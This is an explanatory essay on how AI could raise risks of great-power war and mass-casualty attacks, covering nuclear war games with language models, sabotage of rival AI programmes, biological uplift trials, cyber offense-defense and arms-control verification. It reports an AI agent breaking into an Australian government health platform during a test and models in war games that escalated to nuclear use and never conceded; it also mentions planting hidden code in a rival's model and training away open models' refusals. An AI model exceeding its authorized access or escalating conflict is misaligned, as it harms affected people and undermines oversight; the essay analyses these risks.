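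GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when it faced a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in one of six cases without a deadline and in all eight cases with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. After a nuclear signal or strike, the other side reduced its level of force only a quarter of the time. No model ever made a concession, however badly it was losing.

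There were so few games that one game changes a model's percentage by seven points. The game also required one side to win, and no real cities were at stake. However, Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were much more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

AI Frontiers objects that such studies reveal little about real command systems, because no leader would let a model make nuclear decisions. Models have no real nuclear wars to learn from, an enemy could mislead them with false data, and politicians are unlikely to hand over the most important decision of their lives. The article cites a review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

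This is a strong objection to treating Payne's percentages as a forecast of nuclear launches, but a weaker one to concerns about AI advice. AI Frontiers doubts that leaders would follow a model against their own judgement, but a briefing can influence how they form that judgement. If a model drafted a president's options in a crisis and left out every concession, the president might never see the option that would end the crisis.

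### Promises of human control

Several nuclear states have promised to keep AI away from the decision to launch. Horowitz lists France, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. The three Western states made this promise in a joint statement in 2022, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. A 2025 American defence law also calls for a human in the loop.

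Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi went further in November 2026, agreeing in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

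Horowitz's list does not include Russia, which has the most warheads, or the other four nuclear states. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Payne refers to experiments suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible if it is backed by an automated system, because people have less power to call it off. A government could then gain a bargaining advantage by giving up the human control that others had promised to keep.

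The promises also concern the final decision more than the information behind it. A president who has six minutes and a single AI-generated assessment still makes the decision but can do little to check the assessment. AI Frontiers suggests that Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would ever have considered letting a machine decide. If so, their agreement mainly formalizes an existing restraint and does not cover the parts of the system where governments do want to use AI.

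### Rivals that cannot measure each other

Countries can count a rival's ships, aircraft and missiles. They can roughly estimate its data centres, but that is a poor guide to what its AI can do, and researchers dispute even the standard tests of AI models. It is harder still to know how a test score translates into fighting strength. The retired American general Jack Shanahan told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

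A simple bargaining model, based on James Fearon's work on the causes of war, shows how disagreement about who would win can prevent a peaceful settlement. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 units, and a war would cost each of them 20. If both think the first state has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it expects 40 from fighting and the other expects 20. Any division that gives the first state between 40 and 80 is then better for both than war. But if the first state puts its own chances at 80 per cent and the second puts its own at 70 per cent, they expect 60 and 50 from fighting. That adds up to more than 100, so no division can give both states as much as they expect from war.

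AI could make both sides overconfident in this way. Rendall and colleagues add that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. The first side could not account for this weakness, and the rival could not reveal it without losing the advantage.

People have misjudged new weapons before. According to AI Frontiers, many people before the First World War believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, and this belief encouraged the rush to war in 1914. In the 1950s Americans worried about a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, neither of which existed.

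Nuclear weapons limit the danger of war from misjudged strength, since they can make even a certain victory not worth the damage. A leader would have to underestimate that damage, for example by believing that AI could stop retaliation or keep the fighting limited. Uncertainty can also make leaders cautious, and Fearon's case against a disarming strike relies on this effect. Misjudged strength is therefore a more plausible cause of a war that leaders expect to stay limited than of a planned nuclear war.

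### Attacking a rival's AI programme

A preventive war is one begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Brundage, who calls it preemptive, thinks AI makes such a war more likely because the balance of power could seem to change within weeks or months. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to develop the ideas and habits that made mutual deterrence fairly stable. AI Frontiers adds that leaders tend to see AI as a contest with a single winner. China deters the United States with about 16 per cent as many warheads, but its leaders would not tolerate having only 16 per cent of America's AI capability.

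In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using this fear to slow the race. They expect great powers to use cyberattacks, or even strikes on data centres and power supplies, to sabotage any rival that tries to build superintelligence alone. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each side would know that rushing to build superintelligence would fail, so each would have reason to develop AI slowly.

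In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims about a scenario in which the United States leads in AI and China might sabotage it. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent.

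The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. This is not an estimate of the chance of war, because the United States might repair the damage and carry on. But even by the estimates of someone who takes the proposal seriously, the dangerous outcome is about two-thirds as likely as the intended one.

Whether an attack makes sense for the saboteur depends on a comparison. Let *q* be the chance that the rival would otherwise gain a decisive lead, *s* the chance that the attack prevents it, and *L* the loss if it happens. Let *w* be the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war and *W* the loss from such a war. Attacking is worthwhile only if

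*qsL* > *wW*.

With illustrative values of 0.3 for *q*, 0.5 for *s*, 60 for *L* and 100 for *W*, the attacker should accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 9 per cent. If the rival's programme is harder to stop, so that *s* is only 0.1, the limit drops to 1.8 per cent.

A country could lower *s* by hiding its AI work in hardened underground sites or spreading the training of a model across many places. Delaney replies that computing power is currently concentrated and easy to damage, and that protecting it would take time in which the rival could catch up. A saboteur might also plant hidden code in a model, or merely claim to have done so, which would make the owner reluctant to use the model for military work.

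The leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, so *w* is hard to ignore. Citing studies by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND and by Peter Wildeford and Delaney, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would lead them to estimate a low *q*. However, the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

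Timing is another difficulty, because no event as clear as a missile launch marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. The leader could expand its computing in small steps and never give its rival an obvious moment to act. Delaney answers that vague limits can deter too. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would. This is a fair point about restraint, but vague limits are also easy to cross by accident.

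Sabotaging a rival's AI programme also involves a trade-off between effectiveness and risk. Cyberattacks are already common and carry a fairly low risk of war, but a determined rival might keep its programme going despite them. Missile strikes would do more damage and be far more dangerous. Governments are therefore most likely to choose cyberattacks, even though these are less likely to work, and would be tempted to escalate if they failed.

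The proposal would also require some strange policies to work. Delaney suggests that its supporters build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can watch and disrupt each other's work. But if China's hackers can enter a data centre to sabotage a model, they can also steal the model.

### Taiwan's chip factories

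Factories in Taiwan make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would add to the tension and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. In Fearon's auction, each side will accept a higher risk of nuclear war when the prize is more valuable. If a government would lose 100 units in a nuclear war, and the chips meant it would lose 15 units rather than 10 by backing down, the risk it would accept would rise from 10 to 15 per cent.

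An invader might gain little from seizing the chip factories, however, because the fighting could destroy them or cut off the foreign machines and materials they need. That risk gives both countries a reason to avoid war as long as they depend on the factories. The reason is weaker for a country that has lost access to the best chips or learned to make its own. In either case, China might accept losing the factories, particularly if its rival would lose more.

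Taiwan was a possible cause of war long before its chips mattered for AI, so nobody can say how much they add to the danger. A war there could also remove the restraint on attacking AI programmes elsewhere. Delaney notes that strikes on American data centres would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over the island.

### An intrusion that no government ordered

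On 23 September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI model had hacked into a government health platform. Hall reports in *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that the intrusion happened on 18 June, during an internal test in which the model was researching public health spending. OpenAI learned of it in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, and then only through a general email address. Albanese said the incident exposed no personal information. OpenAI apologised for its handling of the matter (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*), and in October it disclosed another hack of an Australian government agency.

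The news broke while Xi was visiting Washington. An opinion article in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) argues that the incident raised, for the first time, the prospect of AI committing hostile acts without a political decision. Australia, a close ally of the United States, had little reason to suspect an American attack, but China or Russia might have suspected one.

If an American AI model broke into another country's computers without orders from the American government, the intrusion would be very unlikely to start a war by itself. Governments spy on each other's computers constantly and rarely respond with force. The danger would be much greater if the model got into a system used for missile warning or military command and the owner discovered it during a crisis. From inside the network, an accident, espionage and preparation for an attack can look much the same. The American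 government could truthfully deny having ordered the intrusion, but a government that had ordered one would say the same thing. Real accidents also make deliberate attackers' denials more believable.

Within days of Albanese's announcement, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Such a channel could help a government innocent of an intrusion explain itself before the other side retaliated, but the government would first have to know about the intrusion. In the Australian case, OpenAI took more than a month to notice what its model had done and several more weeks to tell the Australian government.

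## How far AI puts mass destruction within reach of small groups

Eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine states have nuclear weapons, mainly because the material for a bomb is so hard to make. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 National Academies report, according to which a terrorist group could carry out a nuclear attack only if a state was complicit, its controls failed or it collapsed.

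The Cold War showed how a few governments behave when each can destroy the others. It provides almost no evidence about a world in which thousands of people have such power, so Bostrom had to invent a hypothetical, "easy nukes", to describe one. Making a pathogen requires no rare metal, and a cyberattack requires hardly any material. These weapons have stayed scarce partly because few people have the expertise to make them, and AI could make that expertise easier to acquire.

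### Attackers with nothing to threaten

Deterrence works only if the victim can find out who attacked and can threaten something the attacker values. States usually meet both conditions, because missiles have visible launch sites and governments have cities they don't want to lose. But a victim may be unable to identify a small group that releases a pathogen days before anyone falls ill, or that attacks through computers in several countries. The victim may also have nothing to threaten, because the group's members may live among the people that a retaliating government wants to protect.

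The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how badly police can misidentify an attacker. In June 1994, cult members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. The police suspected a local man who had reported the poisoning and whose wife was among the victims. Nine months later, with its leaders still free, the cult attacked the Tokyo subway.

Governments can still threaten a state that shelters or supplies such a group, and they can punish members they catch. But someone who expects the world to end, or wants to die in the attack, has little reason to care about either, so defence against these attackers has to rely mostly on prevention. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that draws this distinction. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but it mostly cannot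 stop a state programme, which other states have to deter.

### Why Aum Shinrikyo did not kill more people

Aum Shinrikyo had much of what a group would need for mass murder. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached a coming apocalypse. The group had thousands of followers, several trained scientists, its own laboratories, and assets that some estimates put as high as a billion dollars. It bought a sheep station in Australia and looked for uranium there.

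The subway attack in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. The cult had earlier tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, and nobody is known to have died from either. The anthrax was a vaccine strain that could not cause the disease.

Money could not make up for the cult's poor judgement and lack of practical experience. It moved from one weapon to another before mastering any of them, and its secrecy made it hard to get outside advice. It made the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry because its leaders expected a police raid, and the result was impure.

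A capable AI adviser might have caught some of these mistakes. Kempkey and colleagues point out that a manual cannot answer questions, while a human expert who can might also inform the police. AI can answer questions without that risk. It would have helped less with Asahara's impatience or the approaching raid, and it could not have done the cult's laboratory work. Aum is a single case, and it shows only that motive and money were not enough in the 1990s. Whether they are enough today depends largely on how much of the missing skill AI can supply.

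### What smaller wars teach small groups

Armed groups also learn by fighting. Kempkey and colleagues examine whether wars that are not between great powers, including civil wars, proxy wars and conflicts with armed groups, could be within a factor of ten of great-power conflict as a source of catastrophic risk from AI. The common assumption is that these wars matter much less. The paper divides the question into three hypotheses: that smaller wars make great-power war more likely, that they increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, and that they increase the expected harm from loss of control over AI.

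Kempkey and colleagues think the first hypothesis is probably right, and that smaller wars do raise the chance of great-power war. These wars can draw in patrons on opposite sides, disinformation can sour relations between those patrons, and armies can use the battlefield to test AI weapons that others then copy. Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that such wars speed up the spread of military AI, but much less sure that this spread leads to a great-power war. The third hypothesis is the most speculative. A government under attack might rush unreliable AI into service, give it too much authority, and then be too overstretched to notice a problem. This requires countries at war to obtain AI powerful enough to escape control.

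For terrorism, they break the expected harm into three factors:

expected harm = rate of attempts × chance of success × severity.

They then judge how likely each factor is to rise as AI improves. They use the British intelligence services' probability scale, on which "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 per cent, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50, "likely" 55 to 75 and "highly likely" 80 to 90.

| Route | More attempts | More success | Greater severity | Confidence |
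|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and weapons from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| Planning attacks with AI | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| Coordination between groups using AI | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

The paper's best example of the first route is Mexican cartels' use of drones. The cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn drone warfare, though most of the growth in attacks came before those reports. Human skill has spread this way so far, but there is no sign yet that AI knowledge has.

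The cartels' use of drones shows that a cheap weapon can spread quickly among people with a use for it, but not that this spread leads to mass death. A drone that drops a small bomb is very far from a weapon that kills a billion people. Kempkey and colleagues also note that groups with close ties to a local population tend to avoid indiscriminate killing, because they depend on it for recruits and support. The groups that learn most from wars may therefore have less reason to want a catastrophe than a cult like Aum, which had no battlefield experience.

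Several attackers used AI to prepare attacks in 2025, but Kempkey and colleagues found little evidence that it improved the results. They cite a review of public cases, in which AI had apparently given terrorists nothing that would have been hard to get without it.

They stress that their verdicts concern the direction of each change, and that readers should not assume the changes are large. The size of each change matters a great deal when three factors multiply. The verdict "likely" would fit a rise of a tenth in both attempts and success, which would raise expected harm by 21 per cent, but it would also fit a tripling of both, which would raise it ninefold.

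The caveat also limits what they can conclude about their starting assumption, which concerns how much more dangerous great-power wars are than smaller ones. They call it "poorly supported" for the first two hypotheses, but they do not estimate the risk from great-power war, so they cannot say whether it is more or less than ten times the risk from smaller wars. Their paper gives good reasons to study smaller wars but does not establish that these are nearly as dangerous as a war between great powers.

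### Whether AI helps novices with biology

Engineered disease is the most plausible way AI could let small groups cause mass death. Even Fearon, who trusts deterrence between states, thinks somebody would obviously try. Researchers have therefore begun to measure "uplift", how much better people do with AI than with the internet alone.

The largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone in a real laboratory on tasks that model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so those filters do not explain the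 result.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the central series of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of five individual tasks and got further through most of the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it does not rule out a doubling of the chance of success. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

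Results on computer-based tasks were very different. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program but were new to complex biological experiments, did longer computing tasks either with AI or without it. Across eight sets of tasks, people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better still when working alone, which suggests that the novices did not know how to use them well. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

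Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review this research in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and conclude that AI mainly helps with digital work, while practical skill and physical execution remain substantial barriers. They warn against directly comparing figures from such different studies. A fourfold gain in answering questions about an experiment can come with almost no gain in the ability to carry it out.

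Part of the laboratory result may reflect the quality of the AI available in 2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks from Hong's trial, concentrating on one task that began with a choice people could make entirely on a computer. It found that only 29 people in the AI group had used an approach that could have worked, and 41 per cent of them succeeded in the laboratory. The original analysis had suggested that 56 people chose correctly and only 12 of them succeeded, which made manual skill look like the obstacle. The models had often given bad advice to the people whose approach could not have worked. Models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes.

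If all 60 people who got as far as ordering materials had started correctly and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, because the people who started correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. It also covers only one task, and finishing the whole series would still have been harder. But it is a good reason not to treat the 2025 result as a measure of what AI can do now.

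Practical skill may also be less of an obstacle than it sounds. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object to using the term "tacit knowledge" for everything people learn by doing. They think a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, whereas solving a problem that nobody has written about takes years of experience. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, so many people already have the basic skills.

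Hong's trial partly addresses this, since about 94 per cent of participants failed to finish even though they had a laboratory and materials. But they had only 39 four-hour sessions, or about a month of full-time work, and no teacher. Aum worked on its weapons for years. The trial is better evidence about an isolated beginner than about a patient group that can recruit one trained biologist. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise a bad answer.

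Hundreds of thousands of trained biologists can do basic laboratory work, and almost none of them have ever tried to harm anyone with it, which is also mildly reassuring. Few people have both the skill and the wish to kill on a large scale, but AI could make the danger worse by giving the skill to people who already have the wish.

### When more effort helps the attacker, and when it stops

AI already does much more of the work in cyberattacks than in attacks that require physical steps, because a program can both find a weakness and exploit it. Defenders can use AI too. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model what happens when both sides become more capable together, and find that attackers gain at first and defenders gain later.

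Suppose a piece of software has *N* hidden flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and repairs *D*, with each side's finds independent of the other's. The attacker can use only those flaws that the defender has missed. The expected number is

*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*,

as long as neither side has found every flaw. With ten flaws and equal effort on each side, the result is as follows.

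| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search very little, they rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort mostly gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once the defender has found half of the flaws, further effort by both sides leaves the attacker with fewer usable ones. An attacker with a fifth of the defender's resources would have a fifth as many usable flaws at each stage, but the number would still peak when the defender had found half.

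Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps that an attacker can concentrate on, while a large one can cover the whole border. The pattern depends on the defender being able to cover every point of attack, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence can do this. If each interceptor stops its missile 80 per cent of the time, growth on both sides favours the attacker, because on average two missiles get through when ten face ten interceptors, and twenty get through when a hundred face a hundred.

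They leave attacks with pathogens for future work. If each new disease needs its own remedy, as Sotos argues, biology may be closer to the missile case. Defences that work against many diseases at once, such as cleaner indoor air, would come closer to covering every point than a separate vaccine for each disease would.

Using the result to predict timing would also require knowing how many flaws remain. Nobody knows this for real software, and new code keeps adding flaws. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, a shorter article for a general audience, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) add that their argument covers only growth in existing capabilities. Entirely new kinds of attack are much harder to foresee, and past attempts to predict whether a technology would favour attack or defence have often failed.

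### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A rough test came on 21 October 2026, when the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released urgent repairs for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before websites could install the repairs. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

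By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks on real sites, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

Defenders used AI to find these flaws, and nobody has shown that attackers found them first. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts this pattern in its later stage, but defenders would also have some successes in the earlier stage. If each side finds three of ten flaws, for example, defenders still repair the three they found. One episode therefore cannot show which stage the world is in.

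The case also shows that the model is too simple in treating a flaw as closed once the defender has found it. Millions of website owners had to install the repair, and attackers learned from its release where to look. If a site never installs repairs, more searching makes it less safe. If each side finds nine flaws out of ten, an attacker can use about one against a well-maintained site and all nine against a neglected one. Progress in AI could therefore make careful organisations safer and leave careless ones much more exposed.

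Hacking websites also falls far short of devastating civilisation. A cyberattack could come close only by stopping essential services, such as power or food distribution, across many countries for a long time. Defenders can often restore damaged systems from backups, whereas deaths in a pandemic are irreversible. The spread of AI hacking tools is easier to observe than the spread of biological weapons, but probably less dangerous.

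### What keeps dangerous capabilities scarce

Lack of physical materials is likely to remain a barrier for longer than lack of information. Chan and colleagues regard DNA synthesis as a critical point of control, because a design on a computer is harmless until someone makes the molecule. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious customers and sequences. This control is weakening as synthesis machines become small enough for a laboratory bench and AI designs sequences that don't resemble any on lists of known dangers. Robots may also replace some manual skill, and in tests AI models have already written instructions that correctly ran a laboratory robot. But no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that researchers then made and confirmed in the laboratory.

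Safeguards on AI models are useful while a company controls access. In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research and Anthropic blocked them. Anthropic acted voluntarily, and Gounder notes that no law offers comparable protection. It could intervene only because the scientists were using a model on its own computers.

Open-weight models remove that possibility. Their developers publish the numbers that make up each model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy in private and try to train away its refusals. The developers cannot take back a model once they have published it. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones, so a safeguard that exists only at the leading companies delays misuse by roughly that long.

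Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how far information about dangerous human pathogens has already spread. It compares 13 open-weight models on a test of practical questions about these pathogens. All 13 scored between 48 and 61 per cent, with Reflection AI's own model, Beam, scoring highest. The median expert, answering questions in their own field, scored below 31 per cent. Beam also needs only a quarter to a third of the computing power that many comparable models use to produce an answer, so it costs less to run.

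Reflection AI rates Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", meaning that the model adds little to the danger from similar open models. This is a reasonable judgement about one release, since withholding Beam would have left the other twelve models available. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so ten releases could each add little and together add a great deal, without any developer having to account for the total. Reflection AI also reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests, but that figure is for the unaltered model.

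Specialised biological tools are at least as hard to contain. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 of them in 76 countries. Among the most advanced tools examined in detail, 61.5 per cent of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect people out of its training data, but other researchers partly restored the missing ability by training it further.

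The evidence suggests that information is spreading within months and practical skill more slowly, while the wish to kill millions remains rare. In the model of many independent actors, AI is therefore more likely to have raised the number of people who know what a biological attack would involve than the number able to carry one out. The number able to carry one out matters more, and it could rise quickly if better models give people more practical help than the models in the last laboratory trial did.

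Governments can still make an attack harder after the information has spread, by screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for unusual outbreaks and preparing treatments. These measures take years to build and work best when other countries adopt them too, because refusing a suspicious order in one country achieves little if the customer can place it in another.

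## Whether a less divided world is attainable, and whether it would be safer

Slowing AI development, like DNA screening, works only if the countries involved act together. If division is the danger, the remedy is some form of coordination, from a telephone line between two capitals to a world government. But rivals may be unable to cooperate that closely, and a united world might be worse than the present one.

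Rivals can rely on an agreement only if cheating is likely enough to be caught. Suppose a state would gain *G* by secretly breaking the agreement, but would lose *L* if the others caught it in time to respond. If the chance of being caught in time is *d*, the state expects to benefit from cheating when (1 − *d*)*G* > *dL*, so the agreement holds only if *d* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). When the gain is a tenth of the loss, inspectors need to catch only one cheat in eleven, but when it is nine times the loss, they need to catch nine in ten. Agreements are therefore hardest to keep when governments think cheating would let them dominate everyone else.

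### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 a government could reasonably think a less divided world was attainable, since only the United States had atomic bombs. That March the American government published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which argued that inspectors could never adequately police national atomic industries, because the same mines and plants could supply power stations or bombs. It proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Inspectors would not need to judge anyone's intentions, because any mine or enrichment plant outside the authority's control would itself be a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no state could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory.

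Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, added swift punishment for violators and removed the great powers' right to veto that punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted states to ban the bomb and destroy their stocks before they settled the controls.

The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to be vulnerable first. The American plan required the Soviet Union to admit foreign inspectors and stop its bomb project while the United States still had its weapons and the knowledge of how to make them. The Soviet plan required the United States to disarm in return for a promise. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work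 without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Historians disagree about how sincere either government was. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific within weeks of Baruch's speech, and Stalin already had a bomb programme that relied partly on espionage. But even sincere governments would have struggled to agree on who should make the first concession. The same problem would arise if the leading country in AI offered to stop development only after its rivals had.

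### Treaties that inspectors could check

By the 1970s, cheating on nuclear agreements had become less tempting. Both superpowers had second-strike forces, so a hundred hidden warheads would have changed little. Cheating had also become easier to detect, because satellites could count missile silos without on-site inspections. The superpowers' 1972 agreements relied on satellites, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. But satellites couldn't count the warheads inside a missile. The agreements limited launchers, and both sides went on fitting more warheads to each missile.

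Later treaties allowed on-site inspections. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the superpowers destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each posted inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for years. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, while covers over the warheads hid their design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections under the treaty.

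The decline of these treaties had little to do with the quality of the inspections. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. It left the 1987 treaty in 2019, after concluding that Russia had deployed a banned missile. American intelligence had detected the violation years earlier, but Washington found no response that would make Russia reverse it. Better monitoring raises *d* but not *L*. The pandemic halted New START inspections in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

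Donald Trump wants a replacement nuclear arms agreement that includes China. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has little reason to agree because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Equal limits would either let China build up to the others' level or require them to make enormous cuts.

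On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin admitted the declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would have to comply with it.

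### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons, but has no inspection system. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made drugs and vaccines but secretly developed weapons. The Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no proof of how large the programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain.

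The programme stayed hidden for so long partly because germ weapons leave little that outsiders can count. The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a factory can switch between the two. A lack of inspection also harms states that keep their word. The United States had ended its own programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later emigrated, recalled that he and his colleagues were sure the Americans were lying. The US government had no convincing way to prove them wrong.

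Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss countries that cheated and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) consider the main obstacle to arms control to be that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove a state is complying, but not so much that it helps a rival attack. New START's warhead covers met both conditions, but nobody has found an equivalent for germ weapons.

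### Counting chips and knowing what they do

Limits on AI hardware would be easier to verify than limits on its use, much as missiles are easier to monitor than germ weapons. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, in factories that depend on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space. A treaty could therefore count chips roughly as earlier treaties counted missile silos. But the chips that train a customer-service program can also train one that breaks into foreign networks, and the two jobs look the same from outside the building.

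In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposes a way to check in which each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that a permitted training run had produced the records on them. If a company secretly used 1 per cent of its chips for a banned project, a random check of 300 chips would catch it about 95 per cent of the time. Digital fingerprints could let inspectors confirm that a record was genuine without a copy of the model leaving the building, much as the covers hid a warhead's design.

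The 95 per cent applies only to chips that inspectors know about. If the banned project used smuggled or home-made chips in an undeclared building, the check would not find it. A limit on chips would also weaken as methods improved. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds a year, a project that needed 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 in five years. A treaty could require a state to destroy a finished model, as it can with a missile, but the model is a file that someone could copy first.

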